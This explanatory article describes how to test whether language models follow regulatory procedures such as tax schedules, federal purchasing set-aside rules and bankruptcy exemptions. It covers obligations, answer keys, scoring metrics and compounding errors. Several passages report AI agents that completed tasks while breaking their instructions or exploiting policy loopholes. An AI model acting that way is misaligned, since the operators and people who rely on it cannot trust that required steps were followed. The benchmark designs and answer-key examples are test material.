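# Measuring whether language models follow long regulatory procedures step by step

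## What following a procedure means, and why a right answer does not show it

A regulatory procedure is a written set of steps, conditions, exceptions and cross-references that an authority requires for deciding a case. Examples include the instructions for an income tax return, the rules for buying equipment for a government office, and a hospital's protocol for treating a suspected stroke. People now use language models for some of this work. Testers usually judge a model by comparing its final answer with a reference answer. This often fails to detect skipped steps, because a model can leave out steps that the procedure requires and still reach the right answer.

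### What makes regulations hard to follow

*Unsnarling the Red Tape* (Chaudhri, Korth and colleagues, 2026), a white paper for the Computing Research Association, traces much of the difficulty to how rules interlock, not only to their number. A firm must first find out which rules apply to it, which may be scattered across statutes, agency rules, guidance and contracts. It then has to resolve exceptions and cross-references, obtain approvals in sequence and keep the required documents. Even a careful reader cannot follow some provisions. In 1995, the Utah Supreme Court found one "entirely inoperable" because its commands contradicted each other.

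A single line of a US tax form can hold several of these difficulties. Schedule A, where taxpayers list deductible expenses, caps the deduction for state and local taxes at $40,000 for 2025. The cap shrinks by 30 cents for every dollar of income above $500,000, but never below $10,000. A married person who files separately must use half of the cap, the income threshold and the minimum. Whoever fills in the line needs the filing status and income from elsewhere on the return, and then carries the result into a total further down. *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026), which uses language models to translate tax forms into programs, gives this example. It treats a form as a set of cells, some supplied by the taxpayer and the rest calculated from earlier cells. Each calculation may be simple, but an error in one cell passes into the cells that depend on it, and nobody can tell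 from a wrong final figure where the error began. The programs can also be long. OpenTaxSolver, a free tax package, contains more than 16,000 lines of code.

Procedures require much besides calculation. A paid tax preparer who has reason to doubt what a client says about eligibility for certain credits must ask further questions and record the questions and answers at the time of the interview, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service (2025), an independent office within the US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The IRS's *Due diligence requirements for knowledge and recordkeeping* gives the example of a new client who claims a daughter and a nephew. The preparer should find out why the nephew is in the client's care, where the children's parents live, and whether the children lived with them for more than half the year. But the same guidance says that preparers generally do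 not have to request specific documents. A model doing this job must identify missing facts and ask for them, which is a different skill from answering an exam question that supplies every fact.

### The basic terms

An obligation is one thing the procedure requires, such as a check, a calculation, a decision or a record. An obligation is active if it applies given the facts of the case. For example, the special amounts for married people who file separately create no active obligation for someone who is single.

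*ContractEval* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) bases its scoring on active obligations, arranged in a graph. It does not count a branch of the rules that the case never triggers as a missed step, and it does not require one fixed path. Suppose a company's refund rules require an eligibility check before approval. A model satisfies the rule if there is evidence that the check came first, regardless of how the model worded the check or combined it with other steps. If the check is missing, the model has failed the procedure even if the customer was eligible.

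Testers score a model against an answer key, which contains reference answers for the final result or for each step. Outcome accuracy is the share of cases in which the model's final answer matches the answer key. Procedural fidelity is the degree to which the model carried out the active obligations correctly and in any required order.

Many recent tests concern agents, which are language models that use tools, such as file readers, search or spreadsheets, over many steps. An agent's trace is the record of its run, including the model's text, its tool calls and their results. An agent's final result may be a change in a database rather than a sentence. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight. The outcome is whether the reservation exists. Because traces are long, researchers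 often use a model judge, a language model that grades another model's output or trace.

### A skipped step in a tax return

For example, suppose a single person under 65 had an adjusted gross income (AGI, roughly total income less a few permitted adjustments) of $80,000 in 2025 and paid $9,000 in medical costs that no insurer reimbursed. US taxpayers may subtract from their income either a fixed standard deduction or the sum of certain actual expenses, which is called "itemizing". This person will choose whichever is larger. Only medical costs above 7.5% of AGI count toward the itemized sum, according to the IRS's *Topic no. 502, Medical and dental expenses*. That floor is 0.075 × $80,000 = $6,000, so $3,000 is deductible. A model that skips the floor deducts the full $9,000.

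Whether the mistake changes the tax bill depends on the person's other itemized deductions. The standard deduction for a single filer in 2025 is $15,750, according to the IRS's *One, Big, Beautiful Bill provisions*. With $4,000 of other itemized deductions, the correct total is $7,000 and the faulty total is $13,000. Both are below $15,750, so both calculations lead to the standard deduction and the same tax.

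With $9,000 of other deductions, the totals become $12,000 and $18,000. The correct return still takes the standard deduction, while the faulty one itemizes and subtracts $2,250 too much. The IRS's *Federal income tax rates and brackets* lists a 22% rate for single filers on taxable income from $48,476 to $103,350. This person's taxable income is in that band on either calculation, so the tax comes out $2,250 × 0.22 = $495 too low. In a third case, with $14,000 of other deductions, the faulty return subtracts the full $6,000 too much.

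| Other deductions | Correct itemized total | Total without the floor | Excess deduction taken | Tax too low by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4,000 | $7,000 | $13,000 | $0 | $0 |
| $9,000 | $12,000 | $18,000 | $2,250 | $495 |
| $14,000 | $17,000 | $23,000 | $6,000 | $1,320 |

If D stands for the other deductions, the excess is

max(15,750, 9,000 + D) − max(15,750, 3,000 + D).

This is zero when D is $6,750 or less. It then rises dollar for dollar with D until D reaches $12,750, and stays at $6,000 above that.

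A tester who checks only the final answer can detect a skipped step only when that step changes the answer. More cases do not help if the step does not affect the answer in any of them. A model that has never applied the medical floor would get full marks on a thousand filers like this one, provided that none had more than $6,750 of other deductions. Two mistakes in opposite directions can also cancel out. Checking the medical line against an answer key would expose the error, but only if the model wrote the line down, and a filer who takes the standard deduction does not need to fill out Schedule A, where that line appears.

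Customer-service agents can also reach the right result without following their instructions. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes a simulated airline customer with seven reservations who asks an agent to find the clashing flights and cancel the duplicates. The agent cancelled the right two and received a perfect score of 1.0 from the benchmark, which compares the final state of the database and the agent's closing message with reference answers. The same run scored 85 out of 100 on AgentPex, a tool that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and has model judges check the trace against them. Four times, the agent had written to the customer and called a tool in the same message, which its instructions forbade. It had also failed to look up the reservations afterwards to confirm the cancellations. This second finding is weaker evidence because the look-up came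 from a plan AgentPex generated for the task, not from its list of the airline's stated rules.

How common such cases are depends on what counts as a violation. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on simulated airline and retail tasks, and found violations in 27% to 78% of the runs that the benchmark had recorded as successes. Its definition is broad, so a run is disqualified for leaving a customer's direct question unanswered as well as for breaking a refund policy. GPT-5 also judged the runs, including its own. The results are good evidence that models often finish a task without finishing it properly, but a poor estimate of how often they break binding rules.

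### When any valid method will do

Some test designers prefer not to grade the steps. Anthropic reports that checking for specific tool calls in a set order made its tests brittle, because agents regularly found valid approaches that the designers had not anticipated. It advises that grading what an agent produces is often better than grading the path it took. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, a guide to testing coding agents, also warns against enforcing a rigid sequence of tools on complex tasks.

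The tax example partly supports this view. For the client with $4,000 of other deductions, an experienced preparer might add the full $9,000 of medical costs, see that even this overstated total is below $15,750, and stop there. Skipping the floor is a sound shortcut in this case, and a test that required the multiplication would penalize it. But a model that did not know the rule would give the same final answer, and not knowing the rule will cost money when a client has $9,000 of other deductions. So even someone who cares only about the amount owed has a reason to examine the method, or at least to choose cases in which ignorance of the rule changes the amount.

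The objection does not hold where the law requires a step for its own sake. A surgeon does not ask for consent to find out whether the operation is a good idea, and a successful operation does not make up for operating without it. An agency that intends to cut a person's benefits must notify them so that they have a chance to object, even if the cut turns out to be justified. Documentation lets someone else check the decision later. In all these cases the step itself is required, so reaching the same decision another way cannot replace it.

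Paid tax preparers work under both sorts of requirement. Most of the arithmetic on a return is only a means to the correct amount, so any reliable method will do, but preparers must also make inquiries and keep records even when the amount is correct. The IRS's *Due diligence law, regulations and requirements* lists four requirements for returns that claim certain credits or head-of-household status, a filing status with a larger standard deduction. One is to complete and submit a checklist, Form 8867. In an example from the Treasury regulation, published in the eCFR, the federal government's online edition of its rules, "Preparer C" incurs two penalties on one client's return, one for the head-of-household claim and one for the child tax credit. Each penalty is for the failure of diligence, which a correct refund would not remedy because the preparer would still not have asked the required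 questions or kept the required notes.

The two sorts of step are not always easy to tell apart. An identity check before a refund helps the money reach the right person, so it looks like a means to a result, but a company may also require it for every customer. Anthropic's sample test for a refund agent requires the agent to call an identity-verification tool and also checks that the refund went through. The guide that contains this test also describes a flight-booking task in which Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier model, found a loophole in the airline's policy. The model failed the test as written, but Anthropic thinks it had found a better solution for the user. The airline might disagree, and an official applying a public regulation has far less freedom to look for loopholes on someone's behalf. Anyone designing a test of a regulatory procedure has to decide from the text of the rules, for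 each obligation, which steps allow substitutes. A designer who waits until scoring to decide may be tempted to excuse whatever the model did.

### The IRS's 2026 guidance on AI

Tax practitioners already face a version of this problem. On June 24, 2026, the IRS's Office of Professional Responsibility, which can discipline practitioners, issued an alert on their use of generative AI. *IRS Sets Introductory Guidelines on AI Use for Tax Professionals* (Bramwell, 2026) reproduces the text. The alert applies Circular 230, the existing rules for practice before the IRS. The office interprets due diligence under these rules as requiring practitioners to verify the facts, citations and calculations that an AI system produces. Its list of best practices includes documenting both their AI use and how they verified the output. The office also warns that relying on an AI system for written advice may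 be unreasonable if the system's logic is opaque. The Journal of Accountancy's *IRS outlines AI risks, Circular 230 duties for tax practitioners* reports that practitioners remain fully responsible for work they produce with AI.

The IRS had already told its employees in February not to use generative AI to make binding determinations, according to TaxProf Blog's *IRS Adopts Generative Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026).

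The June alert also tells firms to vet AI tools from outside but does not say how. A firm that did so by checking the final tax on a few sample returns could easily approve a model that ignores the medical floor. It would catch the fault only if one of those returns had medical costs and enough other deductions for the floor to matter.

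## Turning a regulation into obligations, test cases and an answer key

A tester who wants to catch skipped steps has to start from the text of the rule, because the obligations, test cases and answer key all depend on it. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for US government purchasing, has a rule short enough to illustrate the whole process. Practitioners call it the Rule of Two. The contracting officer, the official responsible for the purchase, must let only small businesses compete for a contract if at least two are likely to make competitive offers. The FAR's term for this is a "set-aside".

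### Fixing the version and date of the rule

Two official versions of the rule are in use. The codified version, *19.502-2 Total small business set-asides* (2026), requires the officer to set aside a purchase worth no more than the simplified acquisition threshold unless they determine that there is no reasonable expectation of competitive offers from two responsible small firms. Above that threshold, the officer must set the purchase aside only if there is a reasonable expectation of two such offers and of a fair market price. *Subpart 19.5* exempts purchases at or below a lower limit, the micro-purchase threshold, and purchases from certain required sources, such as suppliers that employ blind people.

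The other version comes from the "Revolutionary FAR Overhaul", a rewrite that began in 2025 and aims to remove provisions that no statute requires. The FAR Council, the group of agencies that issues the FAR, released the new Part 19, which covers small business, on September 26, 2025 (*FAR Overhaul New Model Deviation Text for Part 19*, 2025). The *FAR Overhaul* text applies a single test to every contract above the micro-purchase threshold. The officer must set the contract aside if the officer reasonably expects offers from two or more responsible small firms that are competitive on price, quality and delivery.

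Agencies can adopt the new text before it formally enters the FAR. The General Services Administration (GSA) requires its purchasing staff to follow it instead of the codified Part 19. Virtually all federal agencies have adopted the overhaul's model texts, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*. The permanent rule for Part 19 was still under review when the first formal proposals came out in June 2026, as Government Executive (2026) reported, and the second batch in September did not include it.

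The two versions can give different answers. Suppose an officer has found little evidence on whether two small businesses would make offers for a $100,000 purchase. Under the codified text, the purchase goes to small businesses by default, because the officer has not determined that two offers are unlikely. Under the overhaul text, the duty arises only if there is a reasonable expectation of two offers, so thin evidence may not be enough. That reading is open to argument, because the codified default is also in a statute, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Acquisition Thresholds for Small Business Contractors* (2025). For larger purchases, the codified rules also require the officer to first consider programs for particular groups, such as firms owned by service-disabled veterans, whereas the overhaul's set-aside section only permits the officer to use those programs.

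The overhaul also moved "how-to" details from Part 19 into contract clauses and guidance, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2025) noted. A tester who treats the new Part 19 as the complete procedure may therefore miss steps that used to be there.

The dollar amounts for both versions of the set-aside rule are in the definitions in Part 2, not in the rule itself, and the government adjusts them for inflation every five years. The FAR Council's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025), the final rule for the latest adjustment, raised the micro-purchase threshold from $10,000 to $15,000 and the simplified acquisition threshold from $250,000 to $350,000, effective October 1, 2025. The micro-purchase threshold is instead $2,000 for construction subject to federal wage rules, $2,500 for services subject to federal labor standards, and $25,000 for purchases inside the United States that support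 the response to a disaster or certain other emergencies.

Testers should take such figures from the official source. The Congressional Research Service's briefing gives both general thresholds correctly but lists the threshold for subcontracting plans as $950,000, while the final rule sets it at $900,000.

Who counts as a small business also depends on the date. The officer applies the size limit in effect when the agency issues the solicitation (its invitation to bid). The Small Business Administration (SBA) has proposed much higher limits, according to Law360's *Proposed Small-Biz Standards Could Hurt Smaller Cos*. GSA has also published a legislative proposal that would raise the simplified acquisition threshold to $500,000 if Congress passed it. Every test case therefore needs a solicitation date and a named version of the rules. The example below uses the overhaul text and a solicitation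 issued on June 1, 2026.

### Listing the obligations

The officer estimates the value of the purchase, checks for exceptions, researches the market, judges whether two small firms are likely to bid, makes a decision, and documents it where the rule requires. For that judgement, the firms must be within the size limit for their industry, "responsible" (fit to carry out the contract), and competitive on price, quality and delivery.

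Other obligations depend on what the officer decides. An officer who sets a contract aside must include a notice of the set-aside in the solicitation, along with a clause limiting subcontracting if the officer expects the contract to exceed the simplified acquisition threshold. An officer who does not make a required set-aside must document the reason. An officer who rejects a set-aside recommended by the SBA's local representative must notify the SBA in writing within five working days, and generally has to suspend the purchase if the SBA appeals.

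One purchase of laboratory microscopes is worth $14,000 and another is worth $16,000. Both are ordinary new contracts, no required source sells the microscopes, and the SBA has made no recommendation. Three capable small firms offer competitive prices.

| Obligation under the set-aside rule | $14,000 purchase | $16,000 purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the value and compare it with the threshold | Active | Active |
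| Check for required sources and other exceptions | Not active | Active |
| Research which small firms could supply the microscopes | Not active | Active |
| Judge whether two or more are likely to make competitive offers | Not active | Active |
| Decide on a set-aside | Not active | Active (answer: set aside) |
| Document the reason for not setting aside | Not active | Not active |
| Put the set-aside notice in the solicitation | Not active | Active |
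| Add the clause limiting subcontracting | Not active | Not active (value is below $350,000) |

Other parts of the FAR still apply to both purchases, so "not active" means only that this rule does not require the step.

Some rows list steps that the regulation only implies. The overhaul's set-aside section does not explicitly require an officer to estimate the value or research the market, but an officer could hardly apply the threshold or form an expectation about bidders without doing so. A tester should therefore accept substitutes for these steps, such as last month's bids for identical microscopes instead of a new search, but not for the written reason, which the text explicitly requires.

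The required order is also less strict than the table suggests. Research has to come before the judgement, and the judgement before the solicitation. But the set-aside section does not specify when the officer must write down the reason for refusing a set-aside, so a test that required a particular time would add a rule that the section does not contain.

A model's own mistake can activate an obligation. If a model wrongly decides not to set aside the $16,000 purchase, it must give a written reason. The tester can base the answer key for the later steps on either the correct decision or the one the model made. The tester should choose before seeing any runs, because a model that makes one error and then documents it properly will score much better when graded against its own decision.

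### Supplying the rule or relying on memory

If the tester puts the rule in the prompt, a wrong answer usually means that the model misapplied it. If the model has to rely on its training, the error may instead come from an old version of the rule. The government's *Table of effective dates for MPT and SAT* lists general micro-purchase thresholds of $2,500, $3,000, $3,500, $10,000 and $15,000 since 1994. The $14,000 purchase detects a model that still uses the $10,000 figure, because that model will wrongly apply the Rule of Two. The $16,000 purchase is above both thresholds, so it cannot detect this error. Such errors would matter in practice, since about 49,000 awards a year fell between $10,000 and $15,000 in fiscal years 2022 to 2024, according to the FAR Council's figures.

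Supplying the rule means supplying everything it refers to, including the definitions, size limits, required sources and clauses. If the tester leaves out Part 2, the model has to recall the threshold from memory. Running the same cases with and without the text separates errors of recall from errors of application. If an office plans to give the model a search tool, the tester should also run the cases with one. The tester should then grade whether the model finds the version in force, which is not trivial because two official versions are online.

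### Allowing for judgement

A "reasonable expectation" has no numerical definition. The codified text describes past purchases and market research as always important but not the only factors, so a tester cannot replace the officer's judgement with a count of firms.

The tester can mark every term in the rule that calls for judgment, then check whether the facts of each case settle it. If three capable small firms bid competitively for an identical contract last month, the facts settle whether two competitive offers are likely. If research instead finds one strong small firm and another that delivered late on its only comparable contract, careful officers could disagree, and the answer key should accept either decision. The key should still reject an answer that misreads the rule by requiring three firms, even if it reaches an accepted decision. Declining the set-aside without giving a reason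 also misreads the rule, and the key should reject that too.

A test of the Rule of Two that left out all the unclear cases would be simpler to score, but it would mostly check whether a model can compare dollar amounts.

The test also has to specify the model's role. Under the overhaul text, the contracting officer makes the set-aside decision. If the model's job is to prepare a recommendation for that officer, announcing a final decision is an error even when the decision is sound.

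### Where the reference answers come from

One source of reference answers is an executable rule program, which takes the facts of a case and computes the result. It can process thousands of cases with little effort and record the correct answer at each step. This method suits the dollar thresholds well, since a few lines of code could pick the right one for microscopes, a roof repair or disaster supplies. However, the program can cover only what its writers can express in code, and if they misread the law, every case that depends on that reading will be affected. Rerunning the program will not reveal the mistake. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) found a fault of this kind in OpenExempt, a test on bankruptcy law, where rerunning the code reproduced the faulty answer exactly.

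Experts who work the cases by hand can handle facts that call for judgement. If two contracting officers work each case separately, their disagreements help to show where the key should accept more than one answer. But experts are expensive, make mistakes, and may follow their own agency's habits instead of the text. Their answers also go out of date. After the October 2025 adjustment, someone would have had to find and rework every case that fell between the old and new thresholds, while a program that computes the answers would have needed two new numbers.

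Archived official decisions are real, but they make a poor answer key on their own. The file may omit facts that the officer knew, and the officer may have been wrong. Rules also change, so an officer who correctly set aside a $12,000 purchase in 2024 would have had no duty to do so in 2026. The archive is also likely to contain much more reasoning about refusals than about routine set-asides, because the overhaul text requires a written reason only when the officer does not make a required set-aside.

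For the Rule of Two, it makes the most sense to use a program for the thresholds and clauses, experts to settle the judgements or mark them as open, and old files for realistic facts.

### Choosing the cases

Even a short rule has many branches. The micro-purchase threshold depends on the type of purchase. Excluding purchases from universities and research institutes, there are five types: ordinary purchases, construction, covered services, emergency purchases inside the United States, and emergency purchases outside it. Each purchase may be at or below that threshold, between the two thresholds, or above both. Research may find no suitable small firm, one, or several, and the SBA may or may not have recommended a set-aside. That makes 5 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 90 combinations.

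In 30 of these, the purchase is at or below the micro-purchase threshold, so the Rule of Two does not apply and the number of firms makes no difference. If a tester drew combinations at random, about a third of the cases would be of this kind. A better approach is to give every branch several cases and then add the exceptions deliberately. One exception covers orders under contracts that an agency has already awarded to several firms. The law firm Schwabe explains that the Rule of Two does not apply to these orders and that set-asides are at the officer's discretion.

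Pairs of cases that differ in one decisive fact show whether a model has noticed that fact. The two microscope purchases form such a pair. Another pair could compare the $14,000 microscope purchase with a $14,000 roof repair subject to the wage rules. The threshold for the repair is only $2,000, so the Rule of Two applies to it. In a third pair, with contracts worth $340,000 and $360,000, the officer sets both aside, but only the larger one needs the clause limiting subcontracting. A model that sets everything aside would get half of the decisions in the first two pairs right, but it would fail both pairs if the tester required both answers in a pair to be correct. Some pairs should differ only in an irrelevant fact, such as the name of the office making the purchase, to check that the answer stays the same.

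A tester can check whether a model asks for missing facts by leaving one out of the request. For example, the request might omit the estimated value, which a simulated colleague supplies only if the model asks. The test also needs cases in which nothing important is missing, because otherwise a model could do well by always asking questions. In the case of the $14,000 microscopes, for instance, the model does not need the number of small firms that sell them.

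A model may also have seen the cases in training. Using new names and amounts and keeping some cases private both help, but the rule is public, so a model may still answer from memory without reading the text it was given. A tester can check for this by giving the model a clearly labelled hypothetical version of the FAR, with a micro-purchase threshold of $18,000, and asking about a $17,000 purchase. A model that relies on the real, lower threshold will apply the Rule of Two, even though the supplied text doesn't call for it.

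### Generated cases in OpenExempt

In *OpenExempt*, Servantez, Lawsky and colleagues (2026) built a system that generates both the cases and their answers. The cases cover the property that people can keep when they file for bankruptcy in the United States. An exemption protects a category of property from creditors up to a limit, such as $4,450 in a motor vehicle. SARA, an earlier test on tax law, also used a program to compute its answers, but its creators had to write each scenario by hand, which limited it to a few hundred examples.

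OpenExempt divides the work of a debtor's lawyer into five tasks:

1. Decide which state or federal exemptions the debtor may use, given where they lived in the 730 days before filing.
2. Match each asset to the exemptions that could cover it.
3. Calculate the most that each exemption could protect for each asset.
4. Find the smallest total value that must remain unprotected.
5. Choose the best set of laws and list which exemption protects which asset, and for how much.

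The fourth and fifth tasks are harder because several assets can count against the same limit. Suppose exemption X covers up to $2,000 and exemption Y up to $1,000. A $2,000 asset qualifies only for X, while a $1,000 asset qualifies for either. Using X for the smaller asset leaves $1,000 of the larger one exposed, while using Y for the smaller asset protects both in full.

Legal experts labelled more than 500 assets and encoded the exemption laws of the federal government and five states, including per-item limits, mutually exclusive exemptions, and unused amounts that can carry over to another exemption. A solver then searches the legally valid allocations and drops a partial allocation once it can no longer beat the best one found. Language models suggested phrasings for the facts, which a legal professional screened and turned into templates. The cases use templates because a model writing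 each one freely might have changed a material fact.

For each of the five tasks, the system can supply the correct answers to any number of the tasks immediately before it, including none. The first task therefore has one version, the second has two, and so on, for 15 versions in total. The published test has 9,765 samples, and anyone can generate more.

Servantez and colleagues gave 13 models the relevant laws and the facts, without worked examples. They scored the answers with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missing and incorrect items. The harder cases had more assets, longer residence histories and laws from more states. These are some of the results for the fifth task:

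| Model | Basic | Intermediate | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.938 | 0.714 | 0.518 |
| o3 | 0.944 | 0.724 | 0.408 |
| GPT-5 | 0.933 | 0.744 | 0.404 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.569 | 0.136 | 0.033 |

No model scored above 0.63 on any of the five tasks at the advanced level. Newer models have since replaced these, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best models can do now. The more lasting contribution is the method, which locates the cause of a failure by changing one kind of difficulty at a time.

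For the strongest models, long residence histories caused more trouble than large numbers of assets. Going from two assets to eight lowered GPT-5's score on the fifth task by only 0.034, compared with 0.348 for Llama-4-Scout. The reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had perfect or nearly perfect scores when the debtor had lived in one place, and slightly lower scores with two. Moving from three places to four lowered each one's score by at least 0.145. Irrelevant facts and mistaken opinions hardly affected the three strongest models on the first four tasks but substantially lowered their scores on the fifth, so testing only the early steps would have missed the effect of these distractions.

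Supplying correct answers to earlier tasks usually improved later ones, which suggests that earlier mistakes caused many of the failures. But four of the six reasoning models did worse at finding the unprotected total when they were given the correct matches or valuations. Servantez and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that training had taught these models to work a problem from start to finish, so receiving a partly solved one disrupted them. A tester could apply the same technique to the Rule of Two by telling a model that two small firms are likely to bid and checking whether it then adds the right clauses. A model that fails this test might still succeed when it works through the whole case itself.

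OpenExempt gets clear answers by narrowing the law. It excludes exemptions that depend on subjective standards, such as whether an item is "reasonably necessary", and removes or fills in references to outside laws. Each asset description contains every fact needed to decide whether an exemption covers it, so the benchmark does not test whether a model would notice missing facts and ask for them. The scoring accepts dollar amounts within 5% of the reference value. With that margin, an answer that put the $15,000 micro-purchase threshold at $15,700 would be marked correct.

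## Choosing scores, and allowing for the length of the procedure

A tester who has cases and an answer key still has to choose how to score each run, and that choice can change which model looks better. Scores that require every step to be right also fall as a procedure gets longer, so testers have to allow for length before comparing results from different tests.

### Seven scores for the same five tax returns

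Suppose a model prepares five tax returns. Each has ten fields, a field being one line or cell of a form whose value the rules determine, and the last field is the tax owed. The model must also attach whatever forms the rules require. These results are invented:

| Return | Fields right (of 10) | Correct tax | Model's tax | Forms required | Forms attached | Required forms attached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
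| A | 10 | $3,000 | $3,000 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 9 | $7,000 | $7,000 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 8 | $5,000 | $5,600 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 6 | $20,000 | $14,000 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| E | 9 | $4,000 | $3,996 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

| Score | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome accuracy | Returns with the right tax ÷ all returns | 2/5 = 40% |
| Field accuracy | Right fields ÷ all fields | 42/50 = 84% |
| Exact match | Returns with every field right ÷ all returns | 1/5 = 20% |
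| Precision | Required forms attached ÷ all forms attached | 9/11 = 82% |
| Recall | Required forms attached ÷ all forms required | 9/12 = 75% |
| Mean absolute error | Total error in the tax, ignoring its direction ÷ all returns | $6,604/5 = $1,321 |
| Harm-weighted error | Total cost of the errors ÷ all returns | $1,800/5 = $360 |

Outcome accuracy does not detect the wrong field in return B, because the mistake did not change the tax. It also counts the $4 error in return E the same as the $6,000 error in return D. Some tests therefore add a lenient score that allows small errors. *TaxCalcBench* (2025), a test on US tax returns, reports both strict and lenient scores, because models often calculate the tax from bracket percentages instead of the official lookup table, which puts some lines off by a few dollars. With a $5 margin, outcome accuracy in the example rises to 60%. But if the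 instructions require the table, the lenient score counts a return as correct even though the model skipped a step.

Field accuracy gives credit for partial work, but many fields are easy, so it can make a useless model seem partly competent. When Han and colleagues had Qwen 3.6 8B, a small model, translate tax forms into programs, the programs filled 55% of cells correctly but never produced a correct return. Exact match gives no credit for partial work, so Return E, with one field off by $4, scores the same as a blank form. *TaxLab*, a test of tax-filing agents by Columbia University's DAPLab, reports one score of each of these three kinds.

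Precision and recall suit lists of required items, such as forms, questions or records. Testers need both, because a model that attached every IRS form would have perfect recall but poor precision. Neither score shows whether the model filled in the forms correctly, or whether a missing form was trivial. The scores also depend on how the tester averages them. The table pools all the forms, which gives a recall of 75%. Calculating recall for each return and then averaging gives 80%, because the two forms missing from return D count for less.

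Mean absolute error shows how large the mistakes are, but one case can dominate it. Return D accounts for 91% of the total error here, while the median error is only $4. The score also does not show whether the taxpayer paid too much or too little.

The harm-weighted figure uses a formula based on US tax penalties, taken from *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025). Overpaying costs the whole excess. Underpaying costs 20% of the shortfall if the shortfall exceeds both $5,000 and 10% of the correct tax, and nothing otherwise. Declining to answer costs $270, the IRS's estimate of what an average American spends on filing. Return C therefore costs $600, return D costs $1,200, and return E costs nothing.

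Jurayj and colleagues applied the formula to 100 cases from SARA, the older tax-law test. Working directly from the statutes, o3 got 56 cases right and GPT-4.1 got 48. But o3's errors cost an average of $6,432 per case, compared with $533 for GPT-4.1, a gap much larger than the uncertainty in either figure. GPT-5 got 76 right at an average cost of $299, about what it would cost to refuse every case.

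These weights reflect the taxpayer's position. A tax authority would care about the $6,000 missing from return D, which the formula counts only through the penalty. Many procedures have no schedule of penalties, so experts would have to set the weights. A tester should publish the weights next to the unweighted scores.

### How small error rates add up

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent of one another, and it never corrects them. The chance that it gets all n steps right is then pⁿ. With p = 0.99 and n = 100, the model gets every step right in about 37% of cases. With p = 0.999, it does so in about 90%.

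Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearranged the formula to find the number of steps, H, at which the chance of a perfect run falls to s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

For an even chance (s = 0.5), H is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9%. This improvement of less than one percentage point would barely change the score on a test of short questions, but it allows a procedure ten times as long.

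A model's errors are rarely independent, so its accuracy per step is a poor guide to how many whole cases it gets right. In 100-step cases, a model that gets 99% of steps right could make one error in every case and get no case fully right, or it could get every step wrong in 1% of cases and complete the other 99% without error.

Errors bunch together partly because some rules are harder than others. DAPLab found that Claude Opus 5.5's error rate on the medical and dental deduction was 5.2 times its average. A test with many cases that involve such rules would give a very different exact-match score from one with few.

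Errors also spread to later steps. In Han and colleagues' experiment, GPT-6, working without a program or web search, filled 83% of cells correctly but got only 38% of returns right. If errors were independent, 83% accuracy per cell would produce that result only for returns with about five cells. Real returns have far more, so the wrong cells must be concentrated in certain returns, as would happen if one early mistake made every cell calculated from it wrong.

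A mistake can also make later mistakes more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The models had all the knowledge and the plan they needed, but Qwen3-32B, answering without reasoning first, made an error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. The researchers then changed the models' earlier answers in the conversation history to include more or fewer wrong totals. The more wrong totals the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect, so it may matter less for current systems.

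Other departures from independence work in the model's favor. It may notice an error and go back, or two errors may cancel.

### Experiments with longer procedures

*ProcBench*, by Fujisawa, Nobe and colleagues (2024), was an early attempt to measure the effect of length. It has 23 kinds of simple task, such as deleting listed letters from a string one at a time, with 2 to 25 steps. o1-preview, the best overall of the seven models tested, got every step right in 66% of problems with 2 to 6 steps and 33% of those with 17 to 25.

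ProcBench also introduced "prefix accuracy", which measures how far a model gets before its first error. It is the number of correct steps before that error divided by the number of steps in the model's list or the reference list, whichever is longer. A model whose first error is at step 3 of 20 scores 10% even if the 17 later steps are correct. The score also assumes a single correct order, which many regulations do not impose.

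Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, ran a much larger experiment. Each of their 55,000 examples gives a model two numbers and a list of 5 to 95 steps, each of which adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two earlier values. In the harder versions, a step may need a value from up to seven steps back. All 15 models had open weights, meaning anyone can download them, and they ranged from a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters to DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.5. None had tools. The researchers prompted the models to show their steps and put the result between answer tags, and based the main score on the first tagged answer.

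In an earlier version of the paper, with 14 models, average accuracy fell from 61% at 5 steps to 20% at 95. With Kimi-K2.5 added, it fell from 63% to 20%. The strongest model overall was gpt-oss-120b at 60%, and the weakest was Mistral-7B-Instruct at 1.5%. If errors were independent, a model that completes 5 steps correctly 63% of the time would complete 95 steps correctly less than 0.1% of the time. The average stays higher partly because it mixes strong models with weak ones and easy sums with hard ones.

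The models failed in several ways:

- **No usable answer.** These outputs made up 29% of wrong answers at 5 steps and 43% at 95.
- **Too few steps.** In the 14-model version, the share of outputs with fewer steps than the procedure required rose from 24% to 51%.
- **Answering too early.** Some models gave a result before working through the steps. A few then corrected themselves, but the main score still counted the first answer.
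- **Extra steps.** Some outputs continued past the end of the procedure, though this was rare for most models.

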